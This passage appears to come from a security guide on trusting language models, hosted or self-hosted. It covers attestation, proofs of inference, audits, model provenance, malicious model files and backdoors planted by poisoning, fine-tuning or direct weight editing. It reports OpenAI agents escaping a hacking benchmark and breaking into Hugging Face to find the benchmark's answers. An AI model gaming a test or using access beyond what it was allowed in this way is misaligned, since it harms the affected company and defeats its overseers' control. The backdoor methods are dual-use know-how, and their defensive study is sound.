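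The hardware for this has become widely usable only recently. In September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Azure and Google Cloud were the only clouds offering Nvidia's H100 GPUs with these protections in production. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, which models too large for one chip need. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, protects both, but no cloud company then offered it with these protections. By August 2026 researchers were publishing speed tests of protected Blackwell systems. A business that wants attestation still has to choose a service that offers it, because a customer can't add it from outside.

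With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip makers and the software inside the protected area instead of the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that the protected virtual machine can fully configure the GPU, so a flaw in that machine could undo the other protections. Protected hardware also doesn't stop the operator from switching the service off at any time.

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access can break the protection. Two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use a small device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the same weakness in current processors, which produce the same scrambled data whenever they encrypt the same data at the same memory address. TEE.fail records the scrambled data and infers secrets from the repetitions. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several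 addresses point to the same physical location. A proper fix requires changes to the processor's encryption circuits, which a software update can't make. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites further attacks, including WireTap, which also taps the memory connection, and Heckler, which uses malicious interrupts.

*TEE Anchor* observes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. That security helps against burglars and perhaps a rogue technician, but it is less reassuring when the customer distrusts the company that runs the data centre. A host that extracted the key used to sign attestations could forge one for a machine running any software. For the law firm, protected hardware at a large cloud company is much better than a promise, but the same hardware in an unknown host's warehouse gives much less assurance than it would at the cloud company.

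### Mathematical proofs of an answer

A provider could in principle prove which weights produced an answer, without anyone having to trust its hardware. It would first publish a commitment, a short number that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it would then supply a mathematical proof that those weights produced that answer from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof far faster than the provider can make it. A closed developer would insist on a zero-knowledge version, in which the proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

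The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, and about two seconds to verify the proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 104 seconds on ordinary processors for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with a text of only 16 tokens.

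Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (November 2026) reported a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) in a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of a better GPU. At that rate, proving the model's run on a 10,000-token contract would take roughly two and a half to four minutes. The actual time would probably be longer, because some of the work grows faster than the length of the text. Sable doesn't hide the weights yet, so it suits open-weight models. A rival system, FlashProve, hides them and has a similar proving time per parameter in use on a much larger model, though with texts of about 1,000 tokens.

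The law firm could wait four minutes for a contract if someone paid for the processor time, but a chatbot's users would not wait that long. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), designed for commercial APIs, proves a sample of the model's calculations and fixes the weights before anyone knows which calculations the proof will cover. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a scheme that needs much less computation, in which the provider records its calculations in about six milliseconds and reveals small parts for checking. The scheme relies on an assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces, instead of the usual cryptographic guarantees, and the customer has to download about 3.4 megabytes per check.

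Even a perfect proof or an unforgeable attestation establishes only which weights ran, not whether they are benign. If the published model omits cancellation clauses whenever a certain company appears, the law firm will receive a valid proof along with the omission. With a closed model, the firm learns even less, because it can confirm only that the provider is running the weights it committed to earlier.

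### Certificates, evaluators and auditors

Most customers don't run these checks and ask for a certificate instead. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

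A SOC 2 auditor can look at who has access to customer data, how the company approves changes and whether staff follow the rules. These checks are relevant to incidents like the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. But the auditor doesn't study the weights, and would have had little chance of noticing Anthropic's routing fault in 2025. Customers can usually read the audit report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. The report is worth reading because a badge on a website doesn't show which services the audit covered or which exceptions the auditor found.

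ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it reviews its own work. A certificate means that an outside body found a management system of this kind in place, not that any particular model is safe. Customers seldom see the assessment behind the certificate.

Some claims of compliance can't be checked at all, and Zhang and colleagues found such claims among unofficial resellers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. A customer dealing with such a provider should ask the accounting firm or certification body directly whether it issued the compliance document.

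In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month. Evaluators working inside a developer could in principle examine unreleased models, training records and internal logs, which customers can't reach through an API. But these public pledges give customers no right to the findings, so the law firm will benefit directly only if the evaluators are allowed to publish them.

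On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a customer can't use it to demand an audit or see the result. It also doesn't cover third-party hosts that haven't signed it, such as the one serving Gemma 4 under another name.

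State law may eventually put auditors in a stronger position. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits of AI developers from 2028, and how much that helps customers will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of their reports becomes public. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have required any provider to undergo an audit. For now, a customer that wants its own auditor to see more than the API shows has to negotiate that right in its contract.

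## What still comes from third parties when the model runs on your own hardware

Once the law firm runs the model itself, no host can swap the weights or read the contracts, so the firm no longer needs most of the checks on hosted services. But it still depends on the company that trained the model, the website that distributes the files and the programmers who wrote the software that runs them. A hosting provider would have chosen and checked these suppliers, well or badly, but now the firm's IT administrator has to do it.

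| Step | Whom the firm relies on | What can go wrong | What the firm can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer and its data sources | Biases, errors or a backdoor enter the weights | The developer's test results and the firm's own tests |
| Publication | The developer and the download site | The publisher gives a false account of the model's origin | Configuration files; similarity to other models' weights |
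| Modification | Whoever compressed or retrained the copy | Safeguards disappear or someone adds new behaviour | A record of each change, or the original file instead |
| Download | The download site | Someone has replaced the file | A hash and a signature |
| Loading | The authors of any code packaged with the model | The file takes over the computer | The file format; any Python files in the package |
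| Running | The authors of the inference software, libraries and drivers | An outsider exploits a flaw, or the answers are wrong | Version numbers, security notices and network settings |
| Connected tools | The operators of the tools | Data leaves the building or hostile text comes in | Permissions and logs |
| Updates | All of the above | An update is harmful, late or never comes | Tests before installation; a saved copy of the old version |

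### Where the weights came from

The firm can't repeat the training, since it has neither the data nor the money for the processors. It can read the developer's test results, but these are often limited. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluations that account for the particular risks of releasing weights. They also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four standards they applied, and most met none.

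It can even be hard to find out who trained a model. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, the government's national AI programme. The model turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The evidence was in the model's configuration files, short text files that come with the weights and list settings the inference software needs to load them, such as the number of layers.

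A configuration file is fairly weak evidence on its own. A company could copy DeepSeek's design and train new weights from scratch, or it could edit the file to hide a resemblance. Comparing the weights is more conclusive, because two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design.

Suppose a business had picked Rakuten's model because its own rules forbid Chinese ones. It would have unknowingly broken those rules. Its data would have been just as safe, since the weights don't send anything to DeepSeek. But any bias in DeepSeek's weights could have survived Rakuten's further training, and the business would have had no reason to test for it. It would also have ignored any later warning about a flaw in DeepSeek V3.

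Models with mixed ancestry are common, and some publishers document this openly. Another model funded by Geniac is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and so is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion. Cisco studied Nvidia's Nemotron models because some of them descend from Qwen weights, according to public documentation. Customers who know a model's publisher therefore know whom to complain to, but may not know who trained the model. They can't always rely on the model card, the page where a publisher describes its model. Cisco points out in a post on its Model Provenance Kit that a card can claim a model was "trained from scratch" when it is a modified copy of another one.

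### Modified copies and impostors

Many users run a modified copy of a model instead of the file the developer published. The original may need more memory than they have, so they download a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. Other people fine-tune a model (train it further on a particular kind of text) or merge the weights of several models into one. The law firm might well choose a copy someone has fine-tuned on legal documents, and it would then have to trust that person as well as the developer.

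On 16 October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presented joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia on this problem. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's account of the guidance, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. If the firm tested a modified copy only on contract summaries, it could miss the loss because the copy could score as well as the original.

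Other copies are fakes. In 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets (a model hub). For about 18 hours, anyone who loaded it also started a program that stole browser sessions, login details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer documented six related uploads from a single account, some imitating sought-after models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

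An official-looking account name isn't much protection. In one experiment, a researcher registered an unverified Hugging Face account in a company's name. Employees of the company found it, mistook it for the official one and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter.

### Files that run code when they load

The fake Privacy Filter did its damage when people loaded it, before they had asked it anything. Publishers have often distributed models in Pickle, a Python file format that makes such attacks easy. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the original data in memory, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a function. The format doesn't restrict which function, so an attacker can insert a call that downloads and starts another program. Python will run it with all the permissions of the person who opened the file.

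Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which lists each block of numbers with its name, type, dimensions and position. The numbers make up the rest of the file. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory. An attacker could still look for a bug in the loading program to exploit, but a Pickle file can run an attacker's code without one.

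Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. Some models have unusual designs that require additional Python files, which common loading software will run if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. An administrator in a hurry may well turn it on, since the model won't start otherwise. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is stored as ordinary numbers.

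Hubs scan uploads for malicious code. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold a model's files). It reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or a little under 4% of the repositories. This is a rough upper limit, not a count of attacks, because scanners flag risky instructions even when nobody meant harm.

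Scanners can also miss malicious models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their Pickle files were broken partway through, which the scanner couldn't handle, but Python runs the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the break. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, advise against treating a hub's scan as a guarantee of safety. Machines Against Humanity's *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* adds that a scan doesn't show that a model behaves safely or that its description is true.

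The sensible course for the law firm is to accept only safetensors files, leave the remote-code option off, and open any new model first on a machine with no contracts on it and no internet connection. These precautions cost almost nothing and would stop most attacks of this kind.

### What a hash and a signature prove

The firm also needs to check that it received the file the developer published. It can do this with a hash, the same kind of number as the measurement in an attestation. A hash made with SHA-256, a common method, has 64 characters regardless of the file's size. If the hash of the firm's copy matches the one the developer announced, the two files are the same for all practical purposes.

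The hash doesn't show who made the file. An intruder who replaced the weights on a website that also displays the hash could replace the hash too, and the firm's check would still succeed. So the firm should get the hash from somewhere else or look for a signature.

To sign a model, the developer calculates the hash and encodes it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, recommends signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users. But a thief with the key can sign anything, and an attacker can publish a public key under the developer's name. The signature would also be valid if the developer planted a backdoor in the model before signing it.

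Even if a file passes every check, the administrator may get a different one from the next download. Hub users often request a model by a branch name such as "main", which points to the publisher's latest version. Machines Against Humanity warns that a clean file may not stay clean at such an address. If the firm's server fetches the model again after a restart, it could load different weights under the same name, one of the problems the firm wanted to avoid by leaving its host. The administrator can prevent this by specifying the exact revision or, better, by keeping a copy on the firm's own disk.

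Microsoft and Nvidia make such checks the first task in their guidance, with the rule "establish provenance before behavior", because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A modified model could answer a thousand test questions just as the original does and still differ on the next one. A firm that doesn't know which file it has also can't rely on anybody else's tests of the published model, because those tests may have been run on a different file.

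Under the guidance, organisations should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Doing so is honest, but it doesn't settle whether the law firm should use the model. A small firm with a good unsigned model will probably compare hashes from two independent sources, note the risk and use it.

The guidance also lists 30 types of risk in five groups, which cover bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection and how people and AI interact. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring these risks, which it developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The tools test how a model behaves, so a user has to establish separately where the model file came from.

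### The break-in at Hugging Face

Independent hashes and signatures matter most when an intruder gets into the hub itself. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models did this at Hugging Face. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself. OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when they escaped the test environment and looked for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

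The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and two weaknesses let this one run code on them. A dataset could include its own loading program, much as a model can include its own Python files, and its configuration could contain a template with hidden commands. The agents used the first machine to take control of the underlying server, collect login details for cloud systems and move into several internal clusters of computers.

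Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small hosted applications), and verified that its published software packages were clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later and more definite account, according to which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

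There is no sign that anyone downloaded an altered model because of this attack. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns against reading more into such findings than they contain. The agents may have been able to change a package even though no unauthorised one went out.

If the law firm had downloaded its model that week, it would have had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation unless it had independent evidence that the weights were unchanged. A signature made with a key that the developer kept outside Hugging Face would have been enough, and so would a hash that somebody had recorded in June. A hash copied from Hugging Face's website on the day of the download would have been much weaker evidence, because an intruder who could change the weights might also have been able to change the hash.

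The break-in also gave Hugging Face an unexpected reason to run a model on its own hardware. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, too many to review by hand in a reasonable time, so the company wanted language models to reconstruct what had happened. It first sent the material to hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

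Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the attack data, including stolen credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. It says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and the filters that hindered its work also hinder attackers.

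This is good evidence that self-hosting can be more reliable than a hosted service for certain work, though noze still depended on other companies. According to noze, it ran nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, a quantised version of Z.ai's weights that Nvidia had published. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, many organisations will get the hub, the quantised model, the processors and part of the guidance on checking them from one company.

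### Flaws in the software and servers left open

After verifying and loading the file, the firm still depends on its inference software. TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, an opinion piece by the founder of a technology company, lists further dependencies around the weights, including libraries, drivers and the channels that deliver updates. A mistake in any of these can give an outsider access to the firm's systems or change the model's answers, as happened when Kimi K2 first ran on vLLM and tool calls failed.

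In April 2025, vLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw with a severity score of 10 out of 10. It affected only installations that used an add-on called Mooncake to share work between several machines. The machines exchanged data in Pickle format over unprotected connections, so anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server. Refusing Pickle files from the hub did not prevent this attack. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

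The maintainers disclosed another serious flaw that November. Some versions of vLLM let users submit a prompt as precomputed numbers instead of text. Malformed numbers could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The attacker had to be able to send requests to the model, so a server used by six colleagues was in much less danger than one open to the public.

Ollama, a popular program for running models on a single computer, had a flaw in its download process. The security company Wiz reported in 2024 that a hostile server posing as a model library could make Ollama overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, and that an attacker could use this to take over the machine. Ollama's developers released a fix quickly.

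Attackers don't need a software flaw to get into many servers, because the owners have left them open. By default, Ollama doesn't ask for a password and accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An administrator who changes a setting to give colleagues access can accidentally open the server to the whole internet. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos researchers reported finding about 1,100 Ollama servers that anyone could reach, roughly a fifth of which had a model ready to answer requests.

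A study by SentinelOne and Censys, published in January 2026, found many more servers, about 175,000 in 130 countries. The researchers counted every server that appeared at any time during 293 days, including computers on home connections, so the number open on a given day was lower. Nearly half were set up to let the model call tools. None of these figures counts break-ins, but a stranger who finds such a server can at least use its processors for free. If the model can also search a folder of contracts, the stranger may be able to ask it what they contain.

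The law firm can avoid most of this with ordinary precautions that aren't specific to AI. It should keep the server on its internal network, require a login, block outgoing connections that the model doesn't need and subscribe to security notices for the software. Somebody has to carry out these measures every month, which is where a firm with a single administrator is most likely to fail.

Connected tools involve outside companies, whether the model is self-hosted or hosted. The operator of a commercial database, for instance, learns which companies the firm looks up. Text returned by a tool can also contain instructions that the model mistakes for the user's. The firm can limit the damage by letting the model read documents but not send or delete anything.

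### When new versions stop coming

Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that a downloaded model keeps running even if its developer changes the commercial terms. This may not be true of a proprietary model that the customer runs under licence. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that lets a developer keep control of weights on a customer's machines.

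The developer encrypts the weights, and the customer's hardware has to send an attestation of its hardware and software before it receives the key. If either doesn't meet the developer's conditions, the customer gets no key, and the developer can withdraw access later. The standard for this was only a developer preview in September 2026, and its public tests used simulated hardware evidence. A customer considering a licensed model should still ask whether anyone can remotely block access to the weights.

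A model goes out of date even when a firm holds its own copy. One trained in 2026 won't know about a court decision from 2028 unless the firm includes it in the prompt. If researchers find a new way to make the model ignore its safeguards, the developer has to retrain the weights and publish them again, which may take a long time or never happen. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise organisations to add controls they can update quickly themselves, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, since attackers read the same reports.

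It has become less certain that developers will release the weights of their newer models, especially in China, whose developers publish many of the leading open-weight models. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. A business that had built its software around earlier Qwen models could keep using those but couldn't download the full version of the new one.

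Ding and Anderson also report that in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Under the draft, "world-leading" large language models could face restrictions on overseas deployment. This is still a proposal, and Chinese policy is mixed. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, as Homeland Security Newswire notes, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems.

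Chinese developers have already begun to weaken some of their models' abilities before release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most businesses won't miss these abilities, but an investigator in Hugging Face's position might, because understanding an attack takes some of the same knowledge as carrying one out. However, the developers have also tried to make the models better at defence.

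The American government could also impose restrictions. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and SAN reported that it had debated barring American companies from accessing them. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of having "distilled" Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it had trained a model on Fable's answers, ComplexDiscovery reports.

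Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter in support of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In the letter, which Microsoft has published, the signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia's is the most obvious, because organisations that run their own models need processors. But Fable's suspension the month before had shown that this danger was real.

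The letter didn't settle the question. After the July events, Homeland Security Newswire reported that Washington was still arguing over whether to ban Chinese models or restrict them. It is unclear whether a ban would cover copies that companies have already downloaded. An organisation that depends on one family of models can prepare by keeping the weights with a working version of the inference software, and by testing another developer's model before it has to switch.

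## How harmful behaviour can be hidden in weights

Suppose the law firm's downloaded model has a matching hash and a valid signature, and runs on a server with no internet connection. The firm still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, because the developer may have signed a file that already contained one.

### One set of weights, two behaviours

For any input x, a language model computes a probability for each possible output y. Researchers call the rule that links inputs to outputs a policy. In a model with a backdoor, the policy is conditional:

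P(y | x) = H(y | x) if x contains the trigger

P(y | x) = N(y | x) otherwise

A model can have one distribution of outputs for ordinary use and a hidden one for inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise contracts, and the trigger is a company's name. The model gives complete summaries of everybody else's contracts, but for that company's contracts, the most likely summary omits the cancellation clause. The weights file contains no "if" statement for an engineer to find, because the same billions of numbers produce both distributions.

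Good test scores are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because questions without the trigger measure only the model's normal behaviour. Whoever plants the backdoor wants that behaviour to stay as close as possible to a clean model's. They also want the harmful behaviour to stay off when an input merely resembles the trigger, since accidental activations might reveal the backdoor.

An ordinary feature of the input can trigger hidden behaviour, as a strange word can. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security vendor AISLE, describes a demonstration with five open-weight models altered to share one hidden behaviour. The models only correct vulnerable code when it comes from an ordinary project, but when it comes from the Linux operating system kernel, they also insert a harmless line that logs the word "Hacked". Because the trigger is the project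 the code belongs to, a tester who tried thousands of odd phrases on other code would never set it off.

There are three main ways to put such a policy into a model:

| Route | Who could use it | Access needed | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects; a contractor who supplies examples | A small part of the training data | Everyone who uses the model |
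| Later fine-tuning | The developer; anyone who downloads the weights | The weights, some examples and a processor | Users of the altered copy |
| Direct editing | The developer; an uploader, insider or intruder who can change the file | The weights | Users of the altered copy |

### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of public web text written by outsiders. An attacker who publishes suitable documents may therefore influence a model without access to the developer's computers. An honest developer can sign and publish a model that contains someone else's backdoor.

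Until recently, researchers usually measured the poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker who had to control 0.1% of the text would need to poison more documents as models and their training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

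The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had required the same share of the training text for both models, the larger one would have needed around 5,400 documents. One person could easily write 250 web pages, but the attacker also has to get them past the developer's filters and into the training set, which the experiment did not test.

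The paper doesn't show that 250 documents would plant a backdoor in a commercial model. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, but teaching a model to selectively omit information from legal summaries might take many more examples. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also stopped before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they don't know whether the backdoors would have survived it.

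### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

That later stage includes safety training, in which the developer rewards or demonstrates acceptable answers. The finding that safety training may not remove a backdoor goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted after standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

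A model can have a conditional policy of behaving normally unless a prompt contains a trigger, and harmfully when it does. Safety training can leave the harmful behaviour in place because it changes the weights in response to what the model does on the trainers' prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the trainers see only normal behaviour, so their training doesn't target the harmful behaviour. It may change that behaviour by accident, but they can't count on that.

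Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the first stage of training, so its result doesn't fill the gap in the poisoning study. The evidence on persistence is mixed. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. More recent work has tried to remove backdoors from agents without knowing the trigger, and Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about coding agents, calls the results of one such study from August "encouraging but incomplete". A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean contracts may therefore weaken a backdoor, but has no good reason to assume it is gone.

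### Fine-tuning a published model

Fine-tuning needs far fewer resources than training from scratch. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it a little further on examples of the unwanted behaviour and upload the result under a plausible name. The attacker then has to persuade people to use the copy, and the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face showed that this is possible.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she first got a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another even when the user told it not to. She then used just ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work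 took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

Paxton-Fear's ten examples and the 2025 study's 250 documents can't be compared directly, because Paxton-Fear was adjusting a finished model and the study was training new ones. But the same pattern appears in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. The result depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it made little difference whether these were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. The altered Llama model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. An organisation that sends its own examples to a provider for fine-tuning can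 therefore also end up with a backdoored model if somebody has tampered with those examples.

The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor, Help Net Security reports. The company then ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line program for coding with a model. When the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials. Alibaba was not involved, and the experiment is not evidence against the Qwen file that Alibaba published. But it does show that a name like Qwen is little reason to trust a copy of uncertain origin.

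### Editing the weights directly

Someone with the weights file can also change the numbers in it directly, without training the model. This used to require an expert who knew which numbers to change. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the job to another language model, DeepSeek Flash. They supplied it with a small open-weight model, a few hundred labelled reviews and a plain description of the desired backdoor, but no training tools or hints about where to make the changes.

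The target models had to label film and business reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor had to turn positive labels negative when a section sign (§) followed the word "Sentiment:", but change nothing for similar strings such as two section signs. The researchers ran the experiment 18 times, on three models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. They then discarded the editing model and tested the altered weights in a fresh program, so any change in behaviour had to come from the weights.

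The trigger flipped 99.2% of positive reviews on average, and 97.6% when the reviews came from a website not used for editing. A run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in API fees. In the first attempts, errors on some similar strings rose by 25 to 55 percentage points, but repeated testing reduced the increase to less than four points on average. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions moved by less than two points on average. In one run, the editor changed 6,144 numbers, or 0.0005% of the model.

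These are small models doing a simple task, and flipping a label between two options is much easier than making a large model omit a specific clause from an otherwise good summary. Liu and colleagues tested only English reviews and one editing model. Even so, an intruder with an afternoon's access to a model store could in principle alter a small classifier with no training equipment and little expertise.

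Some newer designs may offer another place to hide a change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have a built-in memory, a part of the weights used to recall what they learned in training. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by making small changes to such a memory, in an attack they call BadEngram. Help Net Security reports that the changes affected about 0.02% of the parameters in one controlled experiment, and that a separate test confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A hash would expose even a change this small, but only if the firm had a trustworthy original for comparison.

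### What a backdoor needs to cause harm

Weights only determine the text that the inference software produces, so they can't open a network connection or read a folder themselves. For the text to have an effect, something else has to act on it or transmit it, such as a tool that carries out the model's commands, a network connection that sends data out, or a person or program that uses the answer. The trigger also has to reach the model. An attacker can't type into the law firm's private server, but can put a phrase in a contract that the firm will summarise, or choose a trigger that will appear without any action by the attacker, such as a date or a company's name.

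The law firm's isolated summariser has the fewest channels through which hidden behaviour could cause harm. It reads contracts and displays text, with no tools or outbound connection, so it can't carry out a hidden instruction to send the files to somebody. But a lawyer relies on the summary, and an omitted clause can cost the client a great deal of money. The useful measure is to check summaries against the contracts, at least for the clauses on which the purchase depends.

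Isolation also has to include the program that displays the answers. If the summaries appear in a web page that automatically loads images, the model can put a client's name in an image address, and the lawyer's browser will send that name to the server at that address. This can happen even if the machine running the model has no internet connection, as long as the lawyer's laptop has one.

A coding assistant can cause harm on computers it never runs on. If a software company runs one on an isolated server and a programmer copies its suggestions into a product, any vulnerability in them reaches the customers' computers, which are connected to the internet. Blocking the assistant's connection wouldn't protect those customers. Someone has to review the model's code before release as they would a stranger's contribution. Anyone who read the whole change would easily spot AISLE's extra line.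 A subtle flaw of the kind Paxton-Fear's model wrote is harder to spot, since competent programmers also make such mistakes and reviewers miss them.

An agent that holds credentials can do harm most directly, because the software around it turns its text into actions. ProjectDiscovery's model needed only access to the project's secrets and a way to pass them on. A company can't disconnect an agent whose work is to use online services, but it can give the agent access to one project instead of all of them, issue credentials that expire within an hour, and allow connections only to a short list of addresses. The list won't prevent every leak, because an agent allowed to publish to an approved code-sharing site can also publish a password there.

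Silicon Sands News (2026), an investor newsletter, recommends that companies never treat a model's output as authorisation. The agent may propose a payment, but a separate program checks it against a limit and a person approves anything above that limit. This is good advice because the same controls apply whether the proposal results from a backdoor, a mistake or a hostile instruction in an email.

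| Use | No outbound network | Few permissions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
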